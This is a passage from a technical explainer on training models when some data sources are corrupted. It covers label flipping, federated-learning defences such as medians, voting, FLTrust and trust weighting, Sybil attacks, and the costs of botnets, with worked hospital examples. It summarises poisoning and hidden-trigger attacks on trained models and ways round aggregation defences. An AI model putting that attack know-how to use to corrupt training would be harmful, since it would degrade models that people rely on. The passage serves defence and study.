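where N(t) is the number of rows with a chance of at most t. Raising t adds rows, which shrinks the first term, but also admits more corruption, which increases the second.

Suppose the 20 hospitals have 500 patients each and the model has 20 inputs. Audits suggest that 1% of labels are wrong at eight hospitals, 2% at another eight and 30% at the last four.

| Hospitals used | Rows | d/N(t) + t² |
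|---|---|---|
| Best 8 | 4,000 | 0.0051 |
| Best 16 | 8,000 | 0.0029 |
| All 20 | 10,000 | 0.092 |

Adding the worst four hospitals makes the limit about 30 times larger. The rates can be approximate, since Chaudhuri and colleagues show that knowing them to within a constant factor is enough for the same order of error.

For estimating the mean of bounded data or of a one-dimensional normal distribution, no method beats thresholding by more than a constant factor. For linear regression, the proven lower limit on error is smaller than thresholding's error by a factor of √d, so some method may use the unreliable rows better. The regression result assumes normally distributed inputs and lets the adversary change inputs as well as labels. If every row has at least a one-half chance of being corrupted, estimation is impossible.

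This advice applies to rows that someone may have altered in any way they chose. When labels are wrong at random, a source with 30% wrong labels still carries information. Scott and Zhang's weight (1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the fraction of wrong labels, would give its rows 16% of the weight of clean ones. The theory also assumes that rows are corrupted independently. That assumption fails for a hospital with a 10% chance of having reversed its whole scale, and the trainer should then treat the model fitted to that hospital's data as a single observation with a 10% chance of corruption.

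### Voting among separately trained models

A trainer who has kept the sources separate can also keep a separate model for each one. In *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022), each source trains its own classifier. The system drops classifiers with low accuracy on validation data gathered from all sources, and the rest vote on every new case. The computation runs on encrypted shares, so the servers never see a source's data or model.

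If honest models each make mistakes at a rate p, independently of one another, the vote is right with high probability as long as the number of corrupted sources among m is at most

m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p)).

The formula follows from counting correct votes. With t corrupted sources, about (m − t)(1 − p) models vote correctly, and this number must exceed m/2. With 20 sources, up to eight can be corrupted when p = 0.1, six when p = 0.25 and three when p = 0.4. A majority of uncorrupted sources is therefore not enough if the individual models are weak.

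Real errors are rarely independent. In the hospital example, a classifier that is right 75% of the time fails mostly on patients whose outcomes no model can predict, so the honest models fail on the same patients. The vote is then about as accurate as a single honest model, and it stays that accurate when up to nine hospitals have reversed labels.

In tests with 20 sources, one compromised source was enough to plant a hidden trigger with 100% success in a model trained on the combined data. Chaudhari and colleagues report that voting greatly reduced such attacks with up to nine of the 20 sources compromised. Those attacks target chosen inputs, so the results provide little evidence about label flips across a whole source.

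Voting also recovers part of the accuracy lost by training on small local datasets. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 80.05% for a single source's model to 89.48% for the vote. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 54.03% to 62.76%, close to the 65% of a model fitted to the combined data. The class mixes in these tests differed only moderately, and local models may be weak when sources are extremely different, according to the paper. With one digit per source, the setting where averaging did best for Peng and colleagues, each model would learn only its own digit and the vote would be useless.

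Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, tested voting in network intrusion detection. Three clients each trained a random forest of 100 decision trees, and the server combined all 300 trees into one forest. One client flipped up to 60% of its labels.

| Labels reversed at one client | Accuracy, all 300 trees | Accuracy, that client's own trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
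| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The 200 honest trees outvoted the other 100 each time, as expected when honest trees are almost always right. Two corrupted clients out of three would outvote the honest one, and so would a single corrupted client that sent 300 trees. The study used one simulation run and never had more than one corrupted client. It did not test ordinary averaging of model parameters, so it does not show that voting did better than averaging.

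The 84.33% is puzzling because randomly reversing 60% of the labels in a two-class task leaves more wrong labels than correct ones, so a forest trained on them should be right less than half the time. Muallem and colleagues do not explain the figure. They suggest identifying a client with flipped labels by the falling accuracy of its own trees, but the server needs correctly labelled test data to measure this.

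### What a vote can certify

The vote count provides a guarantee for each prediction. If the leading class has a votes and the runner-up has b, Chaudhari and colleagues show that the prediction stays the same when up to ⌈(a − b)/2⌉ − 1 sources change their votes, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 15-to-5 result therefore holds even if four sources change their votes. If at most four of the 20 hospitals are corrupted, the prediction matches what 20 honest hospitals would have produced, though it may still be wrong.

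The count treats a model's vote as corrupted as soon as one of its training labels changes, which is too pessimistic if only a few labels are wrong. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many flips each model needs before it switches to each other class, then finds the fewest flips across all the models that would change the overall vote. On CIFAR-10 with ten models, half of the correctly classified test images were safe against 219 flipped labels. With 1,000 models, each trained on far fewer images, the figure was 173. On MNIST, it fell from 356 with 12 models to 82 with 1,200.

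In several of their tests, a single model trained on all the data had better certificates than a vote among models trained on parts of it. The certificates count flipped labels rather than corrupted sources, so this result does not contradict the case for keeping sources apart. If CIFAR-10 is split into ten equal parts, each has 5,000 labels, so a certificate for 219 flips does not cover one source whose labels are all flipped, but the simple vote count does. The certificate calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, and it assumes that the inputs are unaltered.

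A few large models are the better choice when mistakes are scattered, and one model per source is better when whole sources are corrupted.

### Weighing a steady loss against a sudden one

The more the median improves on the mean while most hospitals are honest, the more risk of a reversed majority is acceptable. Suppose there are 20 similar hospitals and the spread of honest reports is a tenth of the coefficient. If 11 hospitals are reversed, the mean's excess error is 1.21S and the median's is about 3.5S. The table compares the median's extra error in this case with its advantage when fewer hospitals are reversed.

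| Hospitals normally reversed | Excess error, mean | Excess error, median | Median better on average if the chance of 11 reversed is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04S | about 0 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.16S | about 0 | 6% |
| 8 | 0.64S | about 0.01S | 22% |

If a backwards model does ten times as much harm as its squared error suggests, the 6% in the second row falls to 0.7%. When the model only has to place patients above or below average and data are plentiful, the two rules are equally accurate whether fewer or more than half of the sources have flipped labels, and averaging offers no protection.

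The final table combines these results. "Similar" means that training on any one source alone would produce a reasonable model, and roughly the same one each time. "Very different" means that some classes or effects appear in only a few sources. If corruption rates differ and are roughly known, the trainer should first drop the most corrupted sources and then use the row that fits the rest.

| Expected corrupted share | Honest sources | Sudden failure is tolerable | Sudden failure is very costly |
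|---|---|---|---|
| Below about a quarter | Similar | Median of the sources' fits, or a vote | The same if a corrupted majority is very unlikely, otherwise the mean |
| Below about a quarter | Very different | Mean, with a separate check on each class | Mean, with a separate check on each class |
| A quarter to just under half | Similar | Median or vote; a trimmed mean only if it trims more than the expected share | Mean, unless a trusted dataset can confirm the median's result |
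| A quarter to just under half | Very different | Whichever rule does best on a trusted dataset | No rule without a trusted dataset |
| Possibly half or more | Either | No rule without a trusted dataset | No rule without a trusted dataset |

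## Judging whether most sources are honest

A median or a vote is worth using only if the corrupted share is safely below one half. The trainer cannot tell whether it is from the sources' reports alone, and has to rely on other knowledge about the sources. People usually defend the assumption by arguing that corrupting many sources would cost too much, that every source has a verified identity, or that sources fail independently and so rarely fail together.

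### Two explanations for the same reports

Suppose 14 of the 20 hospitals report slopes near 2 and six report slopes near −2. Either the true slope is 2 and six hospitals have reversed labels, or the true slope is −2 and 14 hospitals have reversed labels. Data from more patients would not show which explanation is correct, for the reason given in the section on medians.

Testing the model on the hospitals' own records does not show whether most of them are honest either. The median is near 2 in both cases. With S = σ², the model correctly places 75% of patients above or below average according to the records of the 14 hospitals that agree with it, and 25% according to those of the other six. The average across all 20 is 60% whichever group is honest (own calculation).

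The trainer can only ask how likely reversal was in the first place. If each hospital reverses its labels independently with probability p, and slopes of 2 and −2 were equally plausible beforehand, the odds that the 14 are the honest ones are

((1 − p)/p)⁸ to 1.

The odds are 43 million to 1 in the majority's favour for p = 0.1 and about 26 to 1 for p = 0.4, but about 26 to 1 against the majority for p = 0.6 (own calculation). The reports are identical in all three cases. Even unanimous reports wouldn't prove that the hospitals are honest, since all 20 would also agree if they had copied a template that defines 100 as the sickest score.

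Defences that look for a suspicious minority, as LFighter does, also assume that most sources are honest. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MUDGUARD*, point out that if attackers may be the majority, it is hard to tell whether a large or a small cluster of updates is malicious. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) states the same limit for every defence that relies on majority structure.

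*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) describes an experiment that produced a model with reversed predictions. The researchers divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals and trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. Fake participants then joined and trained on real records with reversed labels. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5, and reversing a model's ranking turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1.

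| Rule | 5 fakes, 10 hospitals | 10 fakes, 10 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |

Krum's final model was about as informative as before, but its ranking was reversed: its AUC of 0.113 is equivalent to 0.887 in the opposite direction. There were ten fakes and ten honest hospitals, so neither group had a majority. Krum probably favored the fakes because their updates resembled one another more than the honest hospitals' updates did. Mortality at the simulated hospitals ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%.

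FoolsGold did well because it treats agreement as a sign of collusion, but that assumption can be wrong. In another test, five fakes sent random updates, each with its own added noise, so the honest hospitals' updates were more alike than the fakes' were. FoolsGold moved all the weight to the fakes within 16 rounds, and the AUC fell to 0.464.

### What it costs to corrupt a source

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that researchers usually test far more corruption than a real system would face. Earlier studies of attacks and defences assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were compromised. For systems that train on consumer devices, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% realistic when attackers corrupt only the data, as with flipped labels, and at most 0.01% when attackers must break into the device and alter its updates.

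Their main example is Gboard, Google's keyboard app, which had about a billion installations. At their estimate of $25 for a physical device, controlling 25% of these, or 250 million phones, would cost over $6 billion, while controlling 0.1% would cost $25 million (own calculation). An attacker could instead rent or build a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, but its owner has to avoid detection and could earn money more directly from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might compromise a double-digit percentage of installations, but would probably control the server as well.

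At these low shares, even plain averaging lost only a few points of accuracy. With 0.1% of clients flipping labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. That was one client out of 1,000, but it had 50,000 flipped images, while an honest client had about 50 images. On handwritten characters, the paper reports a loss of two points in its introduction and about five in its results. Robust rules mostly lost less than one point even with 1% of clients compromised.

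Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, also call attacker shares of 20% to 50% unrealistic, but they base this on the cost of large botnets and do not measure compromise rates. Of the 14 platforms they surveyed, 11 list no security guarantee against poisoning, so those platforms depend heavily on the assumption that attackers are rare.

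The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% come from earlier surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised devices. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in January that the Kimwolf botnet had infected more than 2 million devices, most of them unofficial Android TV boxes. In June, the site described another botnet, Popa, that had used millions of TV boxes over four years. As a rough check, 2 million devices would be 0.2% of a billion installations, twice the higher limit but far below one half (own calculation).

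The share of compromised sources could be much larger in a system that trains only on one type of TV box. Many boxes are sold with malicious software for a third botnet, Badbox 2.0, already installed, so most of the sources could be compromised from the start. These reports do not describe attacks on model training, but they weaken the argument that botnet owners have better uses for their devices, because a device that already relays traffic for fraud could also send flipped labels.

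### A dozen institutions or three contractors

Percentages such as 0.1% mean little when there are few sources. One institution out of 12 is 8.3%. If three contractors label all the data, one bad contractor is a third of the sources and two are a majority.

For banks and hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue instead that contracts bind the participants, professionals maintain their software, and an attacker would have to stay inside several organisations throughout training and risk prosecution. This is a good reason to doubt that someone will take over most of a hospital consortium. It gives little assurance against mistakes, because a hospital under contract can still accidentally export its scores with the scale reversed.

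Their experiment with 50 institutions does not cover that case either. They corrupted data from a small percentage of the people who supply it, such as bank customers. Even when they concentrated those people in a few institutions, the great majority stayed clean. They found no effect on plain averaging, but that result can't be extended to a consortium in which four of 12 members have reversed labels.

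*XFED* (2026) likewise calls coordinated attacks among institutions unrealistic. However, sources can flip labels without coordinating. Two hospitals with the same wrong export setting will pull the model in the same direction.

### One party with many accounts

Counting sources can't establish that most are honest if one party can register as many as it likes. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave this kind of attack its name, showed that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a party can present more than one, except under conditions that a large system cannot meet in practice.

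None of the obvious substitutes for an authority fully prevents one party from posing as several. A server could ask each participant to solve a computing puzzle, but a party with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. The server must also test everyone at the same moment, or one party can pass the test repeatedly under new names. If three existing members are enough to vouch for a newcomer, three corrupt members can admit any number of fakes.

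Douceur's rule is that if each faulty party can present g identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of faulty identities tolerates only a share φ/g of faulty parties. For a median, φ is one half, so the limit is 5% of parties when g = 10. The rule is cautious because the extra identities also enlarge the total. With g = 10, faulty identities reach half of the total when the faulty share of parties is 1/(g + 1), or 9% (own calculation). In a consortium of 20 hospitals with open registration, one hospital that opens 20 accounts controls 20 of the 39 sources if the others open one each.

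Fake accounts can be very cheap. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published by the University of Cambridge in December 2025, puts the average price of the text-message check that most platforms require for a new account at $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. At those prices, 10,000 accounts would cost about $2,600, $1,000 and $49,300, compared with $250,000 for 10,000 devices at $25 each (own calculation). The real cost is higher where checks fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's worked over 90% of the time.

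These prices are for accounts on social media and shopping platforms, and a federated system may require more than a phone number. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems have adequate protection against fake accounts, and say that a provider without this protection should add it before deploying federated learning. Their limit of 0.1% therefore does not apply where anyone can sign up. Some systems limit how many new clients can join in each round, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025). Even with a limit of one new account per round, an attacker would outnumber 20 honest hospitals after 21 rounds if nobody else joined.

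### What a verified identity guarantees

Hospitals are easier to verify than phone owners because public authorities license them. Tertulino and colleagues tested a system in which the server accepts updates only from hospitals that an authority, such as a licensing board, has approved. The system rejected all 15,785 updates that fake hospitals submitted during training. With ten fake hospitals and plain averaging of updates, the AUC was 0.873 with the check and 0.250 without it.

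The check did not help when an approved hospital had reversed labels. With the largest of the ten hospitals reversed, plain averaging gave AUCs of 0.886, 0.874 and 0.480 in three runs. With the two largest reversed, it gave 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. Replacing the average with a median restored the AUC to about 0.89 in both cases, because the reversed hospitals were a small minority. Verification makes the number of sources meaningful, but the trainer still needs another reason to believe that most of them have correct labels.

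Relying on an authority also means trusting it to vet participants. If it approves fictitious hospitals, the attack works again. Douceur warns especially about systems whose designers don't realize they are relying on an authority. For instance, if a system treats each internet address as a separate participant, a change in how addresses are allocated can remove the protection. A consortium that accepts anyone with a hospital email address has the same weakness.

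### Failures with a common cause

If sources fail independently, a corrupted majority is extremely unlikely. Suppose there are 21 hospitals and each has reversed labels with probability 0.1. The chance that at least 11 have reversed labels is

sum over k from 11 to 21 of C(21, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0000014,

or about 1.4 in a million. (All calculations in the rest of this section are own calculations.)

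Now suppose that all 21 hospitals use the same export software, and that there is a 1% chance of a fault in it that reverses every score. The chance of a corrupted majority becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0000014 ≈ 1%,

which is more than 7,000 times as high. The individual failures hardly matter any more. Adding 20 more independent hospitals would cut the original chance to about 4 in 100 billion, but adding 20 more that use the same software would leave it at 1%.

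A fault that affects fewer than half of the hospitals can still lead to a corrupted majority, because other hospitals can fail individually. The table assumes the same 1% fault and counts a hospital as corrupted if either kind of failure affects it.

| Hospitals using the software, out of 21 | Chance of a corrupted majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 in a million |
| 5 | 34 in a million |
| 8 | 0.13% |
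| 10 | 0.69% |
| 11 or more | 1% |

The calculation that assumes independent failures is also sensitive to the failure rate, and the 10% used here is only an illustration. At 20%, the chance of a corrupted majority is about 1 in 1,000, and at 30% it is 2.6%.

Real compromises often have common causes. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 67% of the devices in the Kimwolf botnet had a remote debugging service switched on by default, with no authentication, and that the devices were suspected of being infected before sale. Someone who assumed each TV box had a small, independent chance of infection would badly underestimate the chance that most boxes of one model are infected.

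Different sources can also mislabel data for the same reason. Hospitals may share record software or a coding manual, and hundreds of annotators may work from one set of instructions. Verifying identities does not help, since every affected hospital is genuine. A common supplier also undermines the argument that corrupting many sources is expensive, because an attacker who breaks into the supplier reaches all its customers at once.

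One remedy is to combine the hospitals' reports within each supplier's group first. Suppose three suppliers serve 11, six and four of the 21 hospitals, and each independently has a 1% chance of a fault that reverses all its customers' labels. A median over all 21 hospitals then has about a 1% chance of getting the sign of the slope wrong. Taking the median within each group, and then the median of the three results, cuts the chance of a zero or wrongly signed slope to about 0.25%.

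Grouping the hospitals makes the result less reliable if the suppliers never fail. The two small groups can outvote the large one, so as few as seven hospitals with reversed labels can reverse the result. When hospitals fail only individually, grouping raises the chance of a zero or wrongly signed slope from 1.4 in a million to about 800 in a million. Grouping is worthwhile only if a shared fault is a serious possibility.

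### Why a good record says little about the margin

The median's error curve is very flat below one half, so good accuracy does not show how close the share of corrupted sources is to that threshold. In the earlier example, where honest slopes varied by a tenth of the coefficient, test R² with S = σ² falls only from 0.499 at 30% corruption to 0.491 at 45%, which would be hard to notice with 1,000 test patients. At 51%, R² is about −1.1. Even the small early fall is visible only on correctly labelled test data.

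A long run of successes is weak evidence as well. If each monthly retraining has a 1% chance of a corrupted majority, three years without one has a 70% chance of happening. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1% would take about 300 retrainings without a failure, or 25 years. The hospitals and their software would also have to stay the same throughout.

If the trainer can see each hospital's report, counting the hospitals in the smaller group is more informative than watching accuracy. If 21 hospitals split 15 to six, the majority would change if five more switched to the smaller group. The split does not show which group is honest, or whether the next five failures would come one at a time or together.

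The safety margin has to be estimated from what the sources share: owners, software, coding manuals, labelling contractors and whoever approves new members. A median across 21 hospitals can withstand ten corrupted ones. If the largest group that shares one of these has eight members, a fault that corrupts all eight leaves a margin of only two among the other 13. If each of those 13 independently has a 10% chance of failing, there is a 13% chance that three or more fail. If the largest group has 11 members, a single shared fault can corrupt a majority, so there is no margin.

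The chance that most sources are reversed can decide which rule to use. In the previous section's comparison, where four of 20 hospitals were normally reversed and a reversed model was especially harmful, the median was better than the mean only if the chance of 11 reversed hospitals was below 0.7%. If hospitals failed independently at a rate of 10%, the chance would be far below that limit, but a 1% chance of a fault in software used by 11 hospitals would exceed it. If all 20 used the software, the fault would make both the mean and the median return the reversed model, so the choice between them would not matter.

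## Training when most sources may be corrupted

Once half the hospitals have reversed labels, the reports cannot show which group is honest. They still contain almost everything else the trainer needs. Suppose 14 of the 20 hospitals have reversed every label, and the trainer has kept the hospitals' data separate. Six fitted models then lie near β and 14 near −β, so the trainer knows β except for its sign. What is missing is the answer to one yes-or-no question, or one bit of information. (Calculations without a named source in this section are own calculations.)

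### Ten checked patients can settle the sign

The trainer can reverse the labels of either group, so that all 20 hospitals agree, and fit one model b to all the rows. This model is close to either β or −β. To find out which, the trainer needs a few trusted patients, whose labels someone has checked. Let p = x·b be the model's prediction for a trusted patient and y the checked label. The squared errors of the two candidates, −b and b, differ by

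Σ(y + p)² − Σ(y − p)² = 4Σyp,

so the trainer keeps b if Σyp is positive and uses −b otherwise.

If b is correct, then y = p + noise, and Σyp equals Σp² plus a normal error with standard deviation σ√(Σp²). The choice is wrong only if this error outweighs Σp², which has probability

Φ(−√(Σp²)/σ).

The size of p is the same for b and −b, so the trainer can choose which patients to check before knowing the sign. With ten patients whose predictions are one standard deviation from the average, Σp² = 10S. If S = σ², the chance of choosing the wrong sign is Φ(−√10), or about 0.08%. It falls to about one in a million if the ten predictions are 1.5 standard deviations from the average. Ten patients picked at random give a higher chance, about 0.5%, because their predictions sometimes all lie near the average. Checking 15 random patients brings it below 0.1%.

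The ten rows only have to choose between two models that 10,000 other rows have already determined. They would be far too few to fit 20 coefficients from scratch. With 500 patients per hospital and 20 inputs, sampling adds about 0.002S of excess error, and the small risk of choosing a reversed model adds another 0.003S on average. On the same data, the excess error is 1.96S for plain pooling and close to 4S for a median of the hospitals' fits.

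### Partial and varied flips are harder

Suppose the 14 corrupted hospitals each reverse a random 30% of their labels. Their fits lie near 0.4β, and the trainer must now choose between β and 0.4β. These two candidates make much more similar predictions than β and −β. If a share ℓ of labels is flipped, the chance of a wrong choice is

Φ(−ℓ√(Σp²)/σ).

For ℓ = 0.3 and the same ten patients, the probability of a wrong choice is 17%. Reducing it to 0.0008 again takes 10/0.3², or about 111 patients. A wrong choice also adds less error, since 0.4β has an excess error of 0.36S instead of 4S.

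Random flips only shrink the fitted coefficients, so if they were the only possible fault, the trainer could take the longest coefficient vector. With other faults possible, that rule would select a hospital that doubles every score.

When corrupted hospitals make different mistakes, the trainer has more than two candidate labelings to choose from. Unrelated mistakes can help the trainer, because six honest hospitals may then be the largest group that agrees. An attacker can prevent this by making a larger group give the same false labels. In digit classification, a source can permute the ten labels in about 3.6 million ways, so identifying the right permutation takes almost 22 bits of information. One trusted image of each digit would usually be enough to identify it. If the flips affect only patients with one condition, only trusted labels for patients with that condition can reveal them.

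### Scoring updates against a trusted dataset

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use trusted examples in every round of federated training. The server holds a small trusted dataset and computes its own update g₀ from it, just as a client would. It then combines the clients' updates in four steps:

1. Measure the cosine similarity between each client's update and g₀. This is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.
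2. Use the similarity as the client's trust score, but replace negative values with zero.
3. Rescale every update to the length of g₀, so that no client gains influence by sending a huge one.
4. Average the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose g₀ is (2, 0) and three clients send the updates (3, 4), (1, 0) and (−5, 0). Their trust scores are 0.6, 1 and 0, so the third client has no effect. Rescaling changes the first two updates to (1.2, 1.6) and (2, 0), and their weighted average is (1.7, 0.6).

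For the hospitals, this works well at first. In least squares starting from zero, honest updates point along Σβ and reversed ones point in the opposite direction, so reversed hospitals score zero even if there are 19 of them. As the model approaches β, honest updates shrink, and sampling error in the trusted dataset increasingly determines the direction of g₀. Reversed hospitals can then get positive scores, so final accuracy depends on how many trusted examples the server has.

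The error limit in Cao and colleagues' theorem has the same dependence on the number of trusted examples. For any number of malicious clients, the distance between the fitted and best coefficients eventually falls below a limit roughly proportional to √(d/n₀), where d is the number of coefficients and n₀ the number of trusted examples, so quadrupling the trusted examples roughly halves the limit. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss (one with a single, well-defined minimum), one gradient step per round, and trusted data from the same distribution as the clients' data. Because it covers the case where every client is malicious, its guarantee can be no better than what the trusted examples could achieve alone.

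The experiments are more encouraging. With fewer than 100 trusted examples and 40% to 60% of clients malicious, the models were as accurate as those trained by plain averaging with no attack. On MNIST, the error rate was 4% with 60% of clients malicious, even though the attackers knew the scoring rule and every client's data.

The trust score measures only the overall direction of an update. If a client flips one class out of ten, its labels for the other nine still match the server's, so its score probably stays positive. The server also leaves its own update out of the average because the trusted dataset is small and may not be typical. These two features help explain why, in the experiment with circles and donuts, a trusted dataset delayed the attack but did not stop it when all ten clients were malicious.

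### Weighting whole sources

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each source with the trusted data before training starts. They define the discrepancy of source i, dᵢ, as the largest difference between any candidate model's error on that source and its error on the trusted data. They then choose weights αᵢ, which are non-negative and sum to 1, to minimise

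Σαᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σαᵢ²/mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the number of rows from source i. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the second favours spreading the weight over many rows. A very large λ amounts to pooling everything, while λ near zero puts all the weight on the closest source. Cross-validation on the trusted data sets λ.

With two classes, the trainer can compute the discrepancy by flipping the source's labels, merging the result with the trusted data, and looking for a classifier that fits both. If one exists, the source disagrees strongly with the trusted data. For a sign classifier that is right for 75% of patients, a reversed hospital has a discrepancy of 0.5 and an honest one has a discrepancy near zero. With six honest hospitals of 500 patients each, the formula gives the 14 reversed hospitals no weight for any λ up to 0.5√3,000, or about 27. The λ in the paper's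 error bound is only about 4.4 at 95% confidence.

Sources that must keep their data private can compute their own discrepancies. A dishonest source could report a false value, so Konstantinov and Lampert suggest running this calculation on trusted hardware.

Their main experiment used photographs of animals and 85 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether an animal is black. They divided the training images into 60 groups of 500, took one group as the trusted dataset, and corrupted up to all 59 others. The table covers two of their six kinds of corruption. In one, every label at a corrupted source becomes the same class; in the other, the source's labels are shuffled. Each entry is how many of the 85 attributes the weighting method predicted clearly more accurately than the alternative.

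| Corrupted sources, of 59 | One class: against geometric median | One class: against trusted data alone | Shuffled: against geometric median | Shuffled: against trusted data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 85 | 3 | 83 |
| 20 | 19 | 84 | 0 | 77 |
| 30 | 85 | 82 | 51 | 71 |
| 40 | 85 | 80 | 77 | 65 |
| 50 | 85 | 76 | 80 | 56 |
| 55 | 85 | 55 | 79 | 38 |
| 59 | 84 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The geometric median of separately fitted models does about as well as the weighting method when a third of the sources are corrupted, but much worse when just over half are. With 55 of the 59 sources corrupted, the weighting method still benefits from the four uncorrupted ones. With all 59 corrupted, it does about as well as training on the trusted data alone, which is the best that could be expected.

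Across all the tests, the method was clearly worse than an alternative in one comparison out of more than 25,000. It counted as clearly worse only if its average error exceeded the alternative's by more than the sum of their two standard deviations, so this count leaves out smaller losses.

### Too few trusted examples, or the wrong ones

Konstantinov and Lampert found that a relatively small trusted dataset is sufficient but left open how the benefit depends on its size. The size needed depends on what the trusted data are used for. About ten patients are enough to choose a sign, but detecting flipped labels for a condition that affects 10% of patients takes more, because a random sample of ten has a 35% chance of including nobody with the condition.

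Mistakes in the trusted labels also make the trainer more likely to choose the wrong sign. If two of the ten checked patients have reversed labels, the chance rises from 0.08% to about 3%. If all ten labels came through the same faulty export software as the hospitals' data, the trainer would almost certainly choose the reversed model. Someone has to check the labels independently, for example by scoring the patients again from their original notes.

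Trusted patients from an unusual hospital can still identify the right sign if that hospital's true predictions are positively correlated with those of the other sources. Using these patients to weight sources is riskier, because both weighting methods reduce the influence of any source that differs from the trusted data, including an honest hospital with different patients. Cao and colleagues found that their method works as long as the two distributions don't differ too much.

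Wang and colleagues object that keeping a trusted dataset on the server defeats the purpose of federated learning. This objection does not apply if the trainer creates the examples. Google, for instance, had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to produce clean data for next-word prediction. The objection is stronger for hospitals, where even a set of ten checked records would contain real patients' data.

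### Returning a short list of models

Without any trusted data, a trainer can still use list-decodable learning, which returns a short list of models and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. Let α now be the share of honest sources. If α = 0.3, three groups of six hospitals could each fit a different set of coefficients perfectly, and any of the three could be the honest group. No method can then guarantee a good single model, and the list needs at least three. If the only possible fault is that a source flips all its labels, two models are enough, however small α is.

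Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019), in *List-Decodable Linear Regression*, study the harder case in which the rows are not grouped by source and the corrupted ones may have any inputs and labels. A simplified version of their argument shows why a short list can work. Suppose the labels have no noise, and we can split the rows into groups, each containing at least a share α of all rows and fitted exactly by its own coefficients. There are at most 1/α groups, so one of them contains at least a share α of the honest rows. The true coefficients also fit those honest rows exactly. If two different sets of coefficients can never agree on that many honest rows, the group's coefficients must be the true ones.

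The last condition is called anti-concentration, and some ordinary data violate it. For instance, a coefficient for smoking has no effect on the rows of non-smokers. Karmalkar and colleagues prove that with random yes-or-no inputs, a list shorter than the number of inputs can fail.

For normally distributed inputs, their algorithm returns a list whose length is proportional to 1/α. One entry is within

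ζ/α + η

of the true coefficients, where ζ is the standard deviation of the noise, η is an accuracy the user chooses, and the true coefficients have length at most 1. This is useful only if the noise is much smaller than α. With S = σ² and α = 0.4, the limit is at least 2.5 times the length of the coefficients, so a model with every coefficient at zero would meet it.

For a fixed η, the running time is (d/α) raised to a power of order 1/α⁸, so it grows only polynomially with the number of inputs d when α is fixed. But at α = 0.4, 1/α⁸ is about 1,500, and the algorithm is too slow to run on real data.

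A faster method may not exist. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) show that about d/α³ rows contain enough information if computing time is unlimited. They also prove that a large class of algorithms, those that use the data only through approximate averages, needs resources that grow as d raised to a power of 1/α. With noise, more data can't reduce the error below roughly σ/α, apart from a logarithmic factor, when there are many inputs and the list has a reasonable length.

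### Grouping by source makes the list affordable

*Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (Das, Jain and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each source supplies one batch of rows and that a share α of the batches is entirely uncorrupted. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time and returns a list of at most 4/α² models. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, each source needs about 1/α rows, and the best model in the list is within σ/√(nα) of the truth, where n is the number of rows per source. This limit shrinks as sources supply more data, unlike the limit for ungrouped rows.

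For 20 hospitals, the algorithm is unnecessary. With 500 patients and 20 inputs, each hospital can fit its own model, and those 20 models form a list with at least one good entry if any hospital is honest. Grouping similar fits shortens the list. At α = 0.4, the theorem of Das and colleagues allows a list of 25 models, more than the number of hospitals. Their method is meant for systems with many sources, such as phones, that each have too few rows to fit a model.

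When data are grouped by source, each source can also choose a model from the list by testing the models on rows it held back from training. An honest hospital would choose a good model, but a hospital with a reversed scale would choose the reversed one. That does no harm if its doctors also read 100 as the sickest score, but it is dangerous if the scale was reversed only during export.

### A few trusted examples pick from the list

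*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes a semi-verified model, in which the trainer has a large untrusted dataset, of which a share α is genuine, and a small number of verified examples. If a method can reduce the untrusted data to a list of m candidate models, about log(m) verified examples are enough to choose among them.

In the hospital example, the number of trusted patients needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. Suppose every wrong candidate is as far from the truth as the fully reversed model, and the trusted patients all have predictions one standard deviation from the average. To keep the chance of a wrong choice below one in a thousand, the trainer needs ten patients for two candidates, 16 for 25 candidates and 23 for 1,000. Wrong candidates closer to the truth are harder to rule out, but they do less damage if chosen.

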